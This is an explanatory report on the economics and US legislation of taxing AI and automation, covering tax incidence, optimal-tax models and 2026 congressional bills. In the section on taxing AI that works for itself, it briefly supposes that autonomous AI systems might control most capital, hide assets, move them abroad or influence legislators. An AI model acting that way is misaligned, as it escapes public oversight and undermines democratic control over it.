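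A 10% tax on the $20,000 service comes to $2,000. If S is 3 and D is 1, buyers bear three quarters of it, or $1,500, and the provider bears $500. If good open-weight models make it easy for buyers to leave, D might rise to 9, and buyers would then bear $500 and the provider $1,500. These values of S and D are illustrations, and Irwin and colleagues list how much of the tax would really be passed on to buyers among the questions that still need research.

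The employer can pass its share on again by charging its customers more. According to Bloomberg Government, a spokesperson for Tom Steyer, who ran for governor of California on a plan that included a token tax, said the tax would apply to "large-scale corporate AI use — not consumers". Under that plan, companies would receive the bill, but companies that use AI also sell to consumers. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation told the same outlet that consumers would ultimately pay an AI excise tax, and called it regressive, meaning it takes a larger share of income from poorer people.

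Faivre and Cen note that higher prices are part of the purpose of a tax meant to discourage automation, because they give companies a reason to use less AI. If the tax is meant to help displaced workers, higher prices are a drawback, since some of those workers will pay them.

Workers can bear part of the tax in other ways. A levy on layoffs adds a possible future cost to each hire, so employers may hire fewer people. A tax on AI use can also hold down pay in jobs where AI makes people more productive, though in the example it slightly improves the worker's chances of keeping the job.

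Shareholders are most likely to bear a tax on unusually high profits. If a developer already charges its most profitable price, a 30% tax on its excess profit doesn't change which price that is, so raising prices would only lose it customers.

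## What do economists conclude about taxing automation?

The textbook advice is to tax what people earn or spend, not what businesses use to make things. A tax on robots or AI used in production breaks that rule. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved a version of the rule in 1971, and most economists who favour taxing automation accept the proof but reject one of its assumptions. They reject different assumptions, so their recommended taxes range from zero to more than the price of the AI.

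### The case against taxing inputs

Suppose an AI service that can replace the $60,000 worker costs $50,000 a year. The worker costs the employer $64,590, so without a tax the employer buys the service. A 30% tax raises the service's price to $65,000, so the employer keeps the worker. A year of someone's work then goes to a task that $50,000 of computing could have done. Diamond and Mirrlees showed that the government could do better by letting the employer automate, taxing people's pay and spending, and using some of the money to compensate the worker.

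Their proof relies on conditions that may not hold:

- The government sets all its other taxes at the best rates.
- It can tax each kind of worker differently, so it can help routine workers without also helping engineers.
- Workers can change jobs, and can borrow while they retrain.
- Companies bear the full cost of their decisions, including harm to others.
- People, not machines, end up using what the economy produces.

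### A tax code that favours machines

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) conclude in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* that existing taxes are not at their best rates. They estimated that the United States taxes labour at an effective rate of 25.5% to 33.5%. The rate on equipment and software was about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax cuts. About half of that fall came from rules that let companies deduct the cost of equipment sooner. The rate is probably still close to 5%, since Congress restored immediate deduction in 2025.

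They then calculated the best tax rates, which depend on how much people cut back on work and saving when taxes rise. They judged the two responses to be similar. But other problems in the labour market already hold employment down, so they concluded that labour should be taxed at a lower rate than capital, 18.22% against 26.65%. Moving to those rates would raise employment by 4.02%, or more than six million jobs at today's level. The welfare gain would be much smaller, equal to 0.38% of consumption.

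With those rates in place, Acemoglu and colleagues see no reason to tax automation, and to that extent they agree with Diamond and Mirrlees. They recommend an automation tax only if Congress leaves the other taxes as they are. The best rate would then be 10.15%, so companies would automate a task only if doing so cut its cost by more than 10.15%. Employment would rise by 1.14%.

The tax would stop what Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so" automation, in which a machine does a person's job only slightly more cheaply. Blocking this kind of automation costs the economy little, and the job saved is valuable because taxes have already pushed employment too low. In the running example, the tax would save the $60,000 job only if the AI service cost more than about $58,000. At $20,000, the service cuts the cost by 69%, so the employer buys it despite the tax.

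Two think tanks, the Tax Foundation and ITIF, object. The Tax Foundation discusses self-checkout machines, which on this view replace cashiers without making anyone more productive. It replies that the argument ignores the work the cashiers go on to do. The model does let workers move to other tasks, but it may undervalue those tasks. ITIF (2020) also disputes the comparison of tax rates and argues that taxing equipment more heavily would slow wage growth.

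Much of the gap could close without a new tax on robots. In Brookings' *Does the US tax code favor automation?* (2020), Acemoglu says the benefit of ending the early deductions is that it would remove an artificial incentive while "leaving automation decisions in the private sector".

### Robots and the pay gap

A robot tax can target people whose jobs robots are taking, which an income tax can't do. A machine operator and a junior engineer on the same salary pay the same income tax, although robots threaten the operator's job and help the engineer. A robot tax leaves companies with fewer robots, so they need more operators and fewer engineers, and operators' pay rises relative to engineers'.

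Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2017), in *Should Robots be Taxed?*, concluded that a tax on robots should be temporary. In their model, workers already in routine jobs cannot change occupation, but young people choose theirs knowing that robots are coming. The government should therefore tax robots only until today's routine workers retire. If the youngest of them are 30 in 2026 and retire at 67, the tax would end by 2063.

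Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning of MIT used evidence on how robots affect wages at different income levels to estimate a suitable tax of between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value, according to Slashdot's *A Modest Robot Levy Could Help Combat Effects of Automation*, a repost of an MIT article. On a $100,000 robot, that is at most $3,700. The rate is low because a robot tax is an inefficient way to reduce inequality. A small tax does almost no damage, since it stops only the purchase of robots that were barely worth buying, but the damage grows faster than the rate.

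In *Optimal Taxation of Robots*, Uwe Thuemmel also found that the best robot tax for the United States would bring only small gains. According to *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026), he advises subsidising robots while automation is new and taxing them once they are cheaper and inequality has widened.

A more recent paper, Nakatani and Miyamoto's *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (2026), gives a lower estimate. It compares taxes on capital income, unskilled wages, robots and consumption in a model of the US economy where automation displaces unskilled workers. In the July version, the best robot tax is zero in the baseline case and the best tax on capital income is small. The paper covers only the long run, after the economy has adjusted, when Guerreiro and colleagues would not tax robots either. Together, the two results suggest that any case for a robot tax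 depends on the transition period.

### When AI replaces better-paid workers

Those robots replace people on modest pay. AI threatens office work, much of it well paid, so the same concern about inequality can justify subsidising AI. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) divides workers into cognitive and manual, and capital into AI and traditional machines. It assumes that AI lowers the pay of cognitive workers relative to manual workers, while traditional machines raise it.

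In such a model, the government wants to help the lower-paid group but can't tell who belongs to it. If it taxes cognitive workers too heavily, some will cut their hours until they earn no more than a manual worker and qualify for the same help. AI lowers cognitive workers' hourly pay, so they would have to work longer to match a manual worker's income, which makes cutting their hours less tempting. The government can then redistribute more, so Growiec and colleagues would subsidise AI and tax traditional machines.

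The advice reverses if AI improves enough to make manual work the better choice. Suppose a bookkeeper's pay falls from $60,000 to $45,000 while an electrician earns $55,000. Bookkeepers would start to consider retraining as electricians, and at about this point Growiec and colleagues would tax AI and subsidise manual work and traditional machines. In their equations, the switch comes when manual workers would gain by passing for cognitive ones, which normally means that manual work now pays more. A universal basic income doesn't change the result, because everyone gets the same amount and the pay gap remains.

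Governments could watch for this in wage statistics, so it could be an alternative to Anthropic's unemployment trigger. But the model comes from a short theoretical note with no suggested rate or date. Workers in the model can't change type, so it doesn't show what would happen to electricians' pay if many bookkeepers retrained.

### Giving displaced workers time

Another group of economists would slow automation because displaced workers can't borrow enough to get through the change. Anthropic cites two models from this group, one by Beraja and Zorzi and one by Lehr and Restrepo, in support of its retention credit.

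Beraja and Zorzi conclude that employers automate too quickly because they ignore the hardship of displaced workers who can't borrow while they retrain. Suppose a bookkeeper earning $60,000 loses her job and can retrain in two years for one that pays $55,000. With no income while retraining, she would earn $440,000 over ten years instead of $600,000. If she could borrow freely, she could spread that loss over the decade by spending about 27% less each year. If she has $20,000 in savings and no lender, she has to live on $10,000 a year for two years or take the first job available.

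Lehr and Restrepo reach a similar conclusion by considering how long people need to adjust. They favour temporary taxes that spread automation over more years, so that more workers can retrain or retire before their jobs go. The drawback is that customers wait longer for cheaper goods. Loans or generous benefits for people retraining would address the borrowing problem more directly, so slowing automation makes most sense if the government can't deliver those in time.

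### The AI layoff trap

In Beraja and Zorzi's model, companies ignore the harm to workers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, argue that companies also harm one another. People who lose their jobs buy less, so companies' total sales fall. The company that automates keeps all the savings but bears only its share of the lost sales.

In a hypothetical industry, ten equal firms each employ 100 workers at $60,000 a year, and an AI service can do one job for $18,000 a year. Automating a job saves $42,000, less the cost of fitting AI into the business. That cost rises as the jobs get harder to automate, from $600 for the first job and $1,200 for the second to $60,000 for the hundredth. Displaced workers recover 30% of their old pay through new jobs or benefits, so each loses $42,000. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, so each layoff costs the industry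 $21,000 in sales. The firm that makes the layoff loses only a tenth of that, or $2,100.

| | Each firm decides alone | All ten firms decide together |
|---|---|---|
| Saving per automated job | $42,000 | $42,000 |
| Lost sales they take into account | $2,100 | $21,000 |
| Jobs automated per firm | 66 | 35 |
| Extra profit per firm | about $59,000 | $357,000 |

When the firms decide separately, they automate nearly twice as many jobs as they would together and earn far less from it, so owners and workers both lose. No firm can avoid this by automating less. If one stopped at 35 jobs while the other nine went on to 66, it would lose about $229,000. An agreement among the ten would probably fail, since each firm would gain by breaking it. The problem grows with the number of competitors and disappears if a single company owns the whole industry.

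Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a Pigouvian tax, which, like a carbon tax, charges people for the harm they do to others. The tax would be $18,900 a year for each automated job, the part of the $21,000 that falls on rival firms. Each firm would then stop after automating 35 jobs. The tax would more than double the price of the $18,000 service, while Dario Amodei's 3% token tax would add $540.

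The tax would collect more from each firm than automation adds to its profit, so owners would gain only if the government returned the money to them. The government could instead spend the money on retraining, which would also reduce the tax needed. The right tax would fall to $10,800 if displaced workers recovered 60% of their old pay, and to zero if they recovered all of it.

Most other policies leave the number of layoffs unchanged in this model. A company that keeps 70% of its profit after tax still wants the largest profit it can get, so a tax on profits doesn't affect how many jobs it automates. Universal basic income raises a company's sales by the same amount whether or not it lays people off. Giving workers shares in their company reduces the problem but doesn't end it. If the model is right, the taxes on capital that OpenAI proposes could fund support for displaced workers but would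 not slow the layoffs.

The size of the tax depends heavily on the assumption that workers spend half their income on their own industry's products, which hardly any do. If they spent 1%, each layoff would cost the industry $420 and the right tax would be $378. Supermarkets, landlords and everyone else would lose the rest of the spending. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that this makes the problem worse, because layoffs in one industry then hurt all the others.

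But the money an employer saves by automating goes to someone. Shareholders and AI providers can spend or invest it, and customers gain if prices fall. If total spending still dropped, the central bank could cut interest rates or the government could cut taxes. In an extension of the model, owners spend part of their profits, which reduces the problem but doesn't necessarily remove it. The argument therefore seems strongest for a sudden wave of layoffs in which owners save most of their gains and governments respond slowly.

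The model also covers only a single period and has not been tested on real-world data. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for industries where profits fall during mass layoffs, since cost-cutting technology should normally raise profits. They acknowledge that displacement has not yet been large or fast enough for this pattern to show. They also accept that a country taxing automation alone could push it abroad, and that the government would have to measure automation at each firm, which is among the hardest things for tax officials to check.

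### Moving taxes from wages to spending

Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* is mainly about how governments would raise money if wages stopped being most people's main income. In the first stage they describe, AI does more and more of the work but people are still the consumers. (Korinek has an unpaid seat on an Anthropic advisory council.)

Taxes on labour become less useful as labour's share of income falls. The most they can raise, as a fraction of national output, is

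s / (1 + e × s)

where s is the labour share and e is the percentage by which people work more when their take-home pay rises by 1%. If e is 0.5, the ceiling is 46% of output when the labour share is 60%, and 9.5% when the share is 10%. American taxes of all kinds come to about 25% of output. Labour taxes alone could in theory still raise that much until the labour share fell to about 29%, but only with a tax rate near 88%.

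Korinek and Lockwood would move to taxes on consumption well before then. Such a tax also falls on wealth that people already have. If it adds 25% to prices, $100,000 of savings buys only $80,000 of goods, as if the government had taken 20% of the savings.

A consumption tax, unlike a tax on investment income, doesn't penalise people for waiting to spend their money. At a 5% return, $1,000 grows to about $4,300 in 30 years, but a 30% tax on each year's return cuts that to about $2,800. The 25% consumption tax reduces what the money can buy by a fifth whether its owner spends it now or in 30 years, so saving is as worthwhile as before.

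Replacing all American taxes with a consumption tax would require a rate of about 37.5%. To keep the tax from being regressive, Korinek and Lockwood suggest taxing each person's income minus savings at rates that rise with that amount. They would also heavily tax rents, which are returns above what an owner needs to make an investment worthwhile. Rents can come from land, radio spectrum, unique datasets or a monopoly in AI.

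Most European countries already tax consumption heavily, yet automation could still strain their budgets. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models the 27 EU countries, which tax labour more than capital and pay for most health care and education out of taxes. In its main scenario, automation raises output by 12%, but the deficit grows by nearly 1% of output if public services expand with demand. Tax revenue rises, but more slowly than output. If governments froze public services, the deficit would shrink by 1.5% of output.

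In their model, consumption taxes also fall short if foreigners own the additional machines and software, because the owners spend the profits abroad, where the tax doesn't apply. The deficit then grows even if public services stay frozen. This matters for any country that buys most of its AI from American companies.

### Token taxes, compute taxes and steel

Korinek and Lockwood accept AI taxes that fall on a person's consumption but not those that fall on a company's equipment. They would accept a token tax on a household's chatbot subscription or a tax on a robot cleaning service, but not an annual charge on the cleaning company's robots. They compare taxing compute now to taxing steel during the industrial revolution.

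Amodei's token tax fails the test if it applies every time a customer uses a model, because many of those customers are companies. Korinek and Lockwood would exempt what businesses buy, including the $20,000 AI service.

Raghuram Rajan, a former head of India's central bank, suggests taxing the AI tokens that companies use. In *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs* (Chicago Booth Review, 2026), he objects, as Gates does, that employers pay payroll tax on workers but not on AI. His tax would start low and rise gradually, so that companies adopt AI when it is more productive and not merely because it is taxed less. He would combine it with a credit for training workers, which companies could claim in thirds over three years as long as the worker stayed employed, even at another firm.

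Rajan's proposal addresses the same imbalance that Acemoglu and colleagues measured. Korinek and Lockwood would remove it by cutting taxes on labour instead. Their solution is cleaner, but Congress would have to replace its largest sources of revenue, and a small tax on tokens would be much easier to pass.

Korinek and Lockwood are open to a tax that influences what inventors build. They cite work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz suggesting that taxes on labour-replacing technology could lead companies to develop tools that help workers instead. Such a tax would work only while labour is still valuable, so governments would have to introduce it early.

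### Taxing AI that works for itself

In the second stage, which is hypothetical, AI systems run companies on their own and use more and more of the economy's output for their own purposes, such as building data centres and power plants. People earn little in wages and buy only a small part of what the economy produces, so Korinek and Lockwood would tax the capital that AI systems control, including computing equipment and robots.

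Some economists treat setting the tax rate as a harvesting problem. A high tax gives people more now but leaves the AI systems less to reinvest, so there is less to tax later. In their basic model, the best annual rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, often put at around 4%.

Suppose AI systems hold $100 trillion of taxable wealth that would grow by 20% a year if untaxed. A 4% tax raises $4 trillion in the first year, about $14 trillion in the tenth and $59 trillion in the twentieth. A 20% tax raises $20 trillion in the first year, but the wealth then shrinks, and the tax raises about $9 trillion in the twentieth year.

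The 4% tax applies to everything the AI systems own, not just to each year's income. With a 20% return, it would take about a quarter of that income. In Korinek and Lockwood's example, the rate rises to about 11% if people care more about evening out their consumption over time.

The model assumes that the government can always collect the tax. It doesn't include AI systems that hide their assets, move them abroad or influence the legislators who set the rate. If AI systems controlled most of the economy, that assumption might be harder to defend than the 4%.

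### Where economists agree and why they differ

These economists would tax automation to correct a specific problem, and in several models the tax shrinks or ends as the problem does. None of them wants a permanent tax on automation to be a main source of revenue while people still do most of the consuming.

| Economists | Problem | Tax on automation | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and colleagues | existing taxes favour machines | 10.15% | when Congress corrects the other taxes |
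| Guerreiro and colleagues | routine workers can't change occupation | a tax on robots | when those workers retire |
| Costinot and Werning | robots widen the pay gap | 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value | not fixed |
| Growiec and colleagues | AI may push office pay below manual pay | a subsidy first, then a tax | not fixed |
| Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas | layoffs cost other firms customers | $18,900 per job in the example | when displaced workers recover their old pay |
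| Korinek and Lockwood | AI systems use most of what they produce | about 4% of AI-owned capital a year | not fixed |

Some of the disagreement comes from which taxes each model includes. Acemoglu and colleagues recommend a 26.65% tax on capital, while Korinek and Lockwood would avoid taxing ordinary returns on capital for as long as possible. Acemoglu and colleagues assume the government can tax only labour and capital, so a cut in one tax has to be made up by the other. Korinek and Lockwood add a consumption tax, which can raise the same money without discouraging saving. The United States has no such tax at the federal level, so it is currently closer to the two-tax model.

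The rest is mostly about facts that nobody yet knows. A robot tax designed to protect low-paid workers would be the wrong tool if AI mainly replaces well-paid ones. How quickly displaced workers regain their lost pay matters even more, because the tax in the layoff model drops from $18,900 to nothing as they do. All the recommended rates come from models, and the estimates for robots draw on machines that could do far fewer jobs than AI may soon do. The models are better evidence about which kind of tax suits which problem than about what rate a legislature should set.

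## What have US lawmakers proposed?

Members of Congress have begun drafting taxes on AI, while economists still disagree about the rate. The most detailed plan is the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which three House Democrats introduced on August 6, 2026. It would tax AI sales at 2% or 3%, close to the 3% Dario Amodei suggested in 2025, and raise those rates if unemployment climbed. Some other Democrats would tax data centres, while others want AI companies to pay but haven't settled how. The bipartisan bills on AI and jobs cover tracking and training but contain no new tax. Congress has not enacted any of these plans.

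| Sponsor | What the plan would tax | Rate | Use of the money | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casar, Foushee and Jacobs | AI tokens or AI revenue | 2% or 3%, rising with unemployment | public-interest jobs | bill, August 2026 |
| Schatz | AI company revenue | progressive, no figures | retraining, public jobs | announced |
| Wyden | data centres' receipts | "low single-digit" | undecided | white paper, August 2026 |
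| Warner | data-centre equipment, through slower deductions | no new rate | retraining | bill, July 2026 |
| Salinas | data centres' electricity | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | housing, public land, clean-up | bill, August 2026 |
| Warren | data centres' energy use | rising with size, no figures | health care, education, jobs | article, May 2026 |
| Kelly | undecided | none | training, energy, water | roadmap |

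### How the token tax would work

Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (H.R. 10044, 2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives with Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs. Ro Khanna became a cosponsor two weeks later. The bill went to the Committee on Education and Workforce and to Ways and Means, the committee that writes tax law.

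The tax would fall on companies that develop, modify or sell access to large foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other AI products run. Some research and non-profit uses would be exempt. According to PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary on a site that tracks legislation, a company would work out two sums each year and pay the larger:

- 2% of the market value of the tokens it processes
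- 3% of what it receives for AI services, plus certain transactions with related companies

The rate is 3% on revenue and 2% on the value of tokens, so the token measure raises a company's tax only when its tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue it reports. In the earlier bundling example, a company valued its AI assistant at $5 although the tokens were worth $18. It owes 36 cents, which is 2% of $18, because 3% of $5 is only 15 cents. If it had valued the assistant at $12, both measures would give 36 cents. A company could therefore understate its AI revenue by up to a third without the token measure raising its tax.

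Casar's office describes a tax on the tokens a company sells, while PolicyRisk refers to the tokens it processes. The difference could be large for a chatbot with many free users. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion from paying customers, who use $10 billion worth of tokens, while free users use another $8 billion worth. The developer would owe $300 million if the tax covers only sales and $360 million if it covers all processing.

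The 2% and 3% rates would apply while an unemployment measure called U-4 is at or below 5%. U-4 adds "discouraged" workers to the official unemployment rate, meaning people who want a job and have looked for one in the past year but have stopped because they think there is nothing for them. U-4 usually runs a few tenths of a point above the official rate, which was 4.1% in September 2026, so these lowest rates would apply now.

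Above 5%, both rates rise by formula without another vote in Congress. OpenAI's thresholds would raise only benefits, and Anthropic's framework contains no new tax even at 10% unemployment. U-4 also counts some of the people that Anthropic's trigger leaves out, but not people who have taken lower-paid jobs.

A banking crisis would also raise the tax. The extra revenue would come in when more people needed work, but AI companies would be paying for a slump they hadn't caused. The Treasury, working with the Commerce and Labor departments, could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency. The tax would apply to transactions starting one year after the bill became law.

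Casar wants the tax to save jobs as well as raise money. The starting rate gives an employer no more reason to keep a worker than Amodei's 3% tax would, and each further percentage point adds only $200 to the price of the $20,000 AI service. Unemployment would have to push the rate far above 3% before the tax changed many employers' decisions about whether to keep workers.

A provider owes the tax on every sale, but a company that runs an open-weight model itself owes it only if the model cuts its workforce costs. If two hospitals use AI to help nurses write up their notes, the one that buys a service will probably pay a little more because of the tax, and the one that runs its own model will owe no tax.

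### Jobs instead of cash

All the revenue would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration in the Labor Department. The agency has the same initials as the Works Progress Administration, which employed millions of Americans during the Depression. It would award competitive grants to states, cities, tribes, schools, colleges, unions and non-profits in 17 areas, including child care, health, housing, conservation and local news.

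The people hired would be adults working at least 30 hours a week. Grant holders would have to offer:

- pay at or above the applicable minimum wage
- health cover comparable to what federal employees get
- at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave

A person, not a machine, would have to do the main duties of each job. Up to a fifth of the fund each year could pay for existing federal training programmes instead. The bill also sets aside $20 million a year from 2027 to 2031 for the Bureau of Labor Statistics to study AI's effects on work, including lower pay and shorter hours.

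Casar (2026) wrote in *Tax AI to Create Jobs* that the aim should be to create jobs as fast as AI eliminates them. The starting tax rate is far too low for that if each AI service replaces a worker. A public job that costs $50,000 a year in pay and benefits would take the tax from 83 services priced at $20,000 each. The tax could fund more jobs for each worker replaced if much AI revenue comes from products that replace nobody, because those sales would be taxed too.

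The tax Casar described in his May article would have measured computing power as well as tokens, and charged more for AI used by big corporations than for AI used by individuals. He also pointed to the Universal Service Fund, which is financed by a charge on telephone companies that officials reset every quarter to meet the cost of subsidised phone service. The August bill measures revenue instead of computing power and ties the tax rate to unemployment. Officials can check the unemployment rate more easily than a forecast of how much money the jobs programme needs, but tying the tax to it doesn't guarantee that the fund will have enough.

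In an interview with The New York Times, Casar answered the economists' objection to taxing what businesses buy. He argued that corporate profits may have nothing to do with AI, while revenue from a tax on AI itself grows as companies use more of it, according to TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*. But AI use can grow without unemployment growing. The computer scientist Serena Booth, who supports the bill, says the tax will raise little if Silicon Valley is wrong about job losses. Even then, it would raise a good deal if companies bought large amounts of AI to help staff they kept.

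He would not pay the money out in cash, because he thinks Americans want to work and finds a small universal basic income "dystopic". He compares offering only training during mass unemployment to giving swimming lessons on the Titanic. Public jobs would help a displaced receptionist who could move into child care, but they would do less for an accountant who would have to take a large pay cut. Wage insurance addresses that problem.

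### Revenue taxes still on the drawing board

Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii planned two bills, according to Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills*. The first would put a "progressive non-deductible excise tax" on AI companies' revenues. "Progressive" presumably means that larger companies would pay a higher rate, though his office gave no figures. If the rate were 1% on the first $1 billion of revenue and 5% on the rest, a company with $500 million in revenue would pay $5 million and one with $20 billion would pay $960 million. Congress would have to tax the combined revenue of related companies, or a large developer could split itself into small ones to pay the lower rate.

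The tax would be non-deductible, meaning companies could not subtract it from their taxable profits. A $600 bill would cost a profitable company the full $600, rather than $474 if the tax were deductible.

The money would fund retraining for workers, who would receive a living stipend and health benefits. It would subsidise state and local governments that hired displaced people. The federal government would also have to retrain workers for jobs in its own agencies.

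The second bill would start "an automatic, whole of government response" if unemployment stayed above 5.5% for two quarters. Regulators and the officials who run grant and loan programmes would then have to prioritise the effect of their decisions on employment. An ordinary recession could push unemployment past that threshold, and the mild one of 2001 would have triggered the response in 2002. Starting the response would cost little, so a false alarm would do little harm.

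In *AI for America*, Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona proposes an AI Horizon Fund to pay for apprenticeships, college courses, better unemployment insurance, and energy and water systems. The largest AI companies would pay into it. Kelly lists three possible bases for their payments: heavy use of power, water and land; profits from AI advertising tools; and AI windfalls. He doesn't choose among them or suggest an amount.

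The choice of charge would decide who pays. A charge on power and land would fall mainly on companies with data centres. A charge on advertising profits would fall on companies like Google and Meta, but not on a developer that sells only subscriptions. A charge on windfalls might raise almost nothing at first. Sen. Mark Kelly wants to draw on the companies' "enormous profits", but Puck News pointed out in *Kelly Releases AI for America*, a round-up from his office, that few big technology companies apart from chipmakers were making profits from AI when he published the plan.

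Kelly would protect the fund from yearly budget fights by making its spending mandatory. Barack Obama and the Teamsters union praised the plan, but Axios saw no clear path for it to become law.

### Taxing data centres

Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, would tax the data centres where AI runs. His plan appears in the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), which came out on the day Casar introduced his bill. New data centres would lose the immediate deduction for equipment, a tax break for capital gains invested in poor areas, and another for trusts that own and rent out property.

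US data centre operators would also pay a new excise tax on their gross receipts (their income before costs). Small local operators and most companies' own IT departments would be exempt. For all but the largest companies, the tax would fall by the share of equipment, by value, installed before 2024. A data centre with $1 million of equipment from 2023 and $4 million from 2025 would get a 20% reduction.

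A tax on receipts is hard to apply to a company that runs its own AI in its own data centre, because no customer pays for the computing. Wyden's staff would therefore treat the centre's receipts as at least its costs plus a profit margin. If a centre cost $100 million a year to run and the margin were 15%, its receipts would count as at least $115 million. An operator that charged its sister company only $60 million would owe $3.45 million at a 3% rate, instead of $1.8 million. The rule would apply to very large companies, for example those with over $25 billion of data-centre assets.

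The staff also cover data centres in space, which would owe the tax on services to American customers. They leave the treatment of data centres abroad for later, although companies could move abroad far more easily than into space.

Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson (2026) object in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, a Tax Foundation analysis, that a small tax on receipts can be a large tax on profit. A 4% tax takes 40% of the profit of a company with a 10% margin, and twice the profit of one with a 2% margin. For a cloud company with a 40% margin, the same tax takes 10% of profit. The objection is strongest for small operators, some of which Wyden would exempt. Casar's 3% tax on revenue has the same weakness.

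Senator Mark Warner of Virginia would raise money without any new tax. His bill, the U.S. Senate's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (2026), would end the immediate deduction for AI data centres and make operators report their electricity and water use. Another of his bills, the U.S. Senate's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* (2026), would dedicate money from that change to workers. Its stated purpose is to draw on AI infrastructure "rather than taxing artificial intelligence usage or innovation directly".

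A data centre would count as an AI data centre if it had at least one graphics chip and used at least 20% of its capacity for AI. The disclosure bill's tax change would only delay deductions, so the Treasury would collect tax earlier and give most of it back later. Lautz and colleagues estimate that the bill would raise $29.9 billion over ten years, with $29.7 billion of that in the first five, and that the change would be losing money by 2034.

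Warner's worker fund would receive the yearly gain from the change for five years, and the general budget would cover the later losses. The $29.7 billion estimate suggests the fund could receive roughly $6 billion a year, though the estimate allows for an exemption for energy-efficient buildings that the fund bill doesn't include. Congress would still have to approve the spending in its yearly budget bills.

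The fund's rules for workers solve a problem in OpenAI's safety-net plan because nobody would have to prove that AI cost them their job. The Labor Department would give priority to people in groups it identified from unemployment claims, wage records and hiring trends, including new graduates who can't find entry-level work. Employers could get grants to retain or retrain staff if they signed an agreement that set targets and pay standards and let the government recover misused money. Anthropic's proposed retention credit would need a similar agreement to stop companies from renaming jobs to claim it.

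In *Why We Need to Tax AI*, Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts calls for an excise tax on the energy that data centres use (Warren, 2026). She gives no rate but writes that bigger data centres should pay more. They would already pay more in total under any tax per unit of electricity, so she may have a rising rate in mind. Under Representative Andrea Salinas's proposed flat tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, a 100-megawatt centre running at full power all year would pay $8.76 million on 876 million kilowatt-hours. Warren would spend the money on health care, education, a jobs guarantee and unemployment insurance, and would also introduce a wealth tax and raise taxes on companies and capital gains. The revenue from Salinas's tax could go to public land, affordable housing and hazardous waste sites, so displaced workers might receive none of it.

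These plans compete with others from the same party. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want to halt data-centre construction until Congress regulates AI, according to NOTUS's *Democrats' Split on AI Grows as a New Plan Emerges*. Wyden and Warner would mainly tax new data centres, so a halt would leave very little to tax. Sanders has also proposed a one-time 50% tax on leading AI companies, payable in shares.

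Critics disagree about whether the immediate deduction favours data centres. Wyden's staff call it an unnecessary incentive. Lautz and colleagues see it as the neutral way to treat any investment, and would tax the resulting profits instead. Leddy reports that Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wants to end subsidies for the industry because he says data centres would be built without them.

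### Counting the jobs first

Republicans and Democrats have found it easier to agree on measuring job losses from AI. Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, introduced the AI Workforce PREPARE Act in December 2025 with fellow Republican Jon Husted and Democrats Maggie Hassan and John Hickenlooper. The federal WARN Act already requires employers to give notice before a mass layoff. The bill would require that notice to state whether AI was a substantial factor, estimate the share of jobs lost to it and describe any retraining, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*.

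The U.S. Senate's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* would create a research hub in the Labor Department, let the department hire up to 20 AI and data experts on temporary terms, and have it track how workers move between at least 15 occupations that AI affects. The department would also study a rapid assistance programme for workers who lose their jobs to AI. The hub would get no new money, and the experts would cost $6 million through 2030.

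Layoff notices may miss AI's main effect on jobs. Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center told a Senate panel in July that data on young workers in exposed fields looked "more consistent with slower hiring than with layoffs", according to the Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). An accountancy firm that stops hiring graduates has no layoffs to report, and the WARN Act generally applies only when a large employer cuts at least 50 jobs at one site. Palagashvili wants employers to add each worker's occupation to the wage records they already file, which would show an occupation shrinking even if no one was dismissed. Warner's fund would give states grants to collect job titles, hours and locations.

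Two other bills would fill gaps in the evidence:

- The U.S. Senate's *Workforce Transparency Act* (2026), from Warner and the Republican Ted Budd, would encourage AI providers to share combined data about how people use their systems for work. Sharing would be voluntary.
- The AI Workforce Impact Study Act, from Foushee and Casar, would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimate the jobs AI has removed and created since 2022.

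The second bill follows a report in which Foushee counted 54,694 job losses in 2025 for which employers cited AI (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Reps. Foushee, Casar Introduce AI Workforce Impact Study Act*, 2026). Employers announced more than 1.1 million cuts that year, so they cited AI for about 5% of them. That share depends on which reasons employers choose to give.

### Credits and grants for training

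Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, have proposed a tax credit for companies worth 30% of what they spend training employees to use, manage and build AI systems. FedScoop reports a cap of $2,500 per employee, which a company would reach by spending $8,333 on one person. The cap is much less than the $44,590 an employer can save by replacing the $60,000 worker. The credit is better suited to a company that plans to keep its staff and wants them to work with AI. Workers who need a new occupation are more likely to benefit from the grants in the Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act, a Democratic bill. Nextgov's *Tech bills of the week* (2026) says the bill would pay for pilot training projects for people at risk of displacement.

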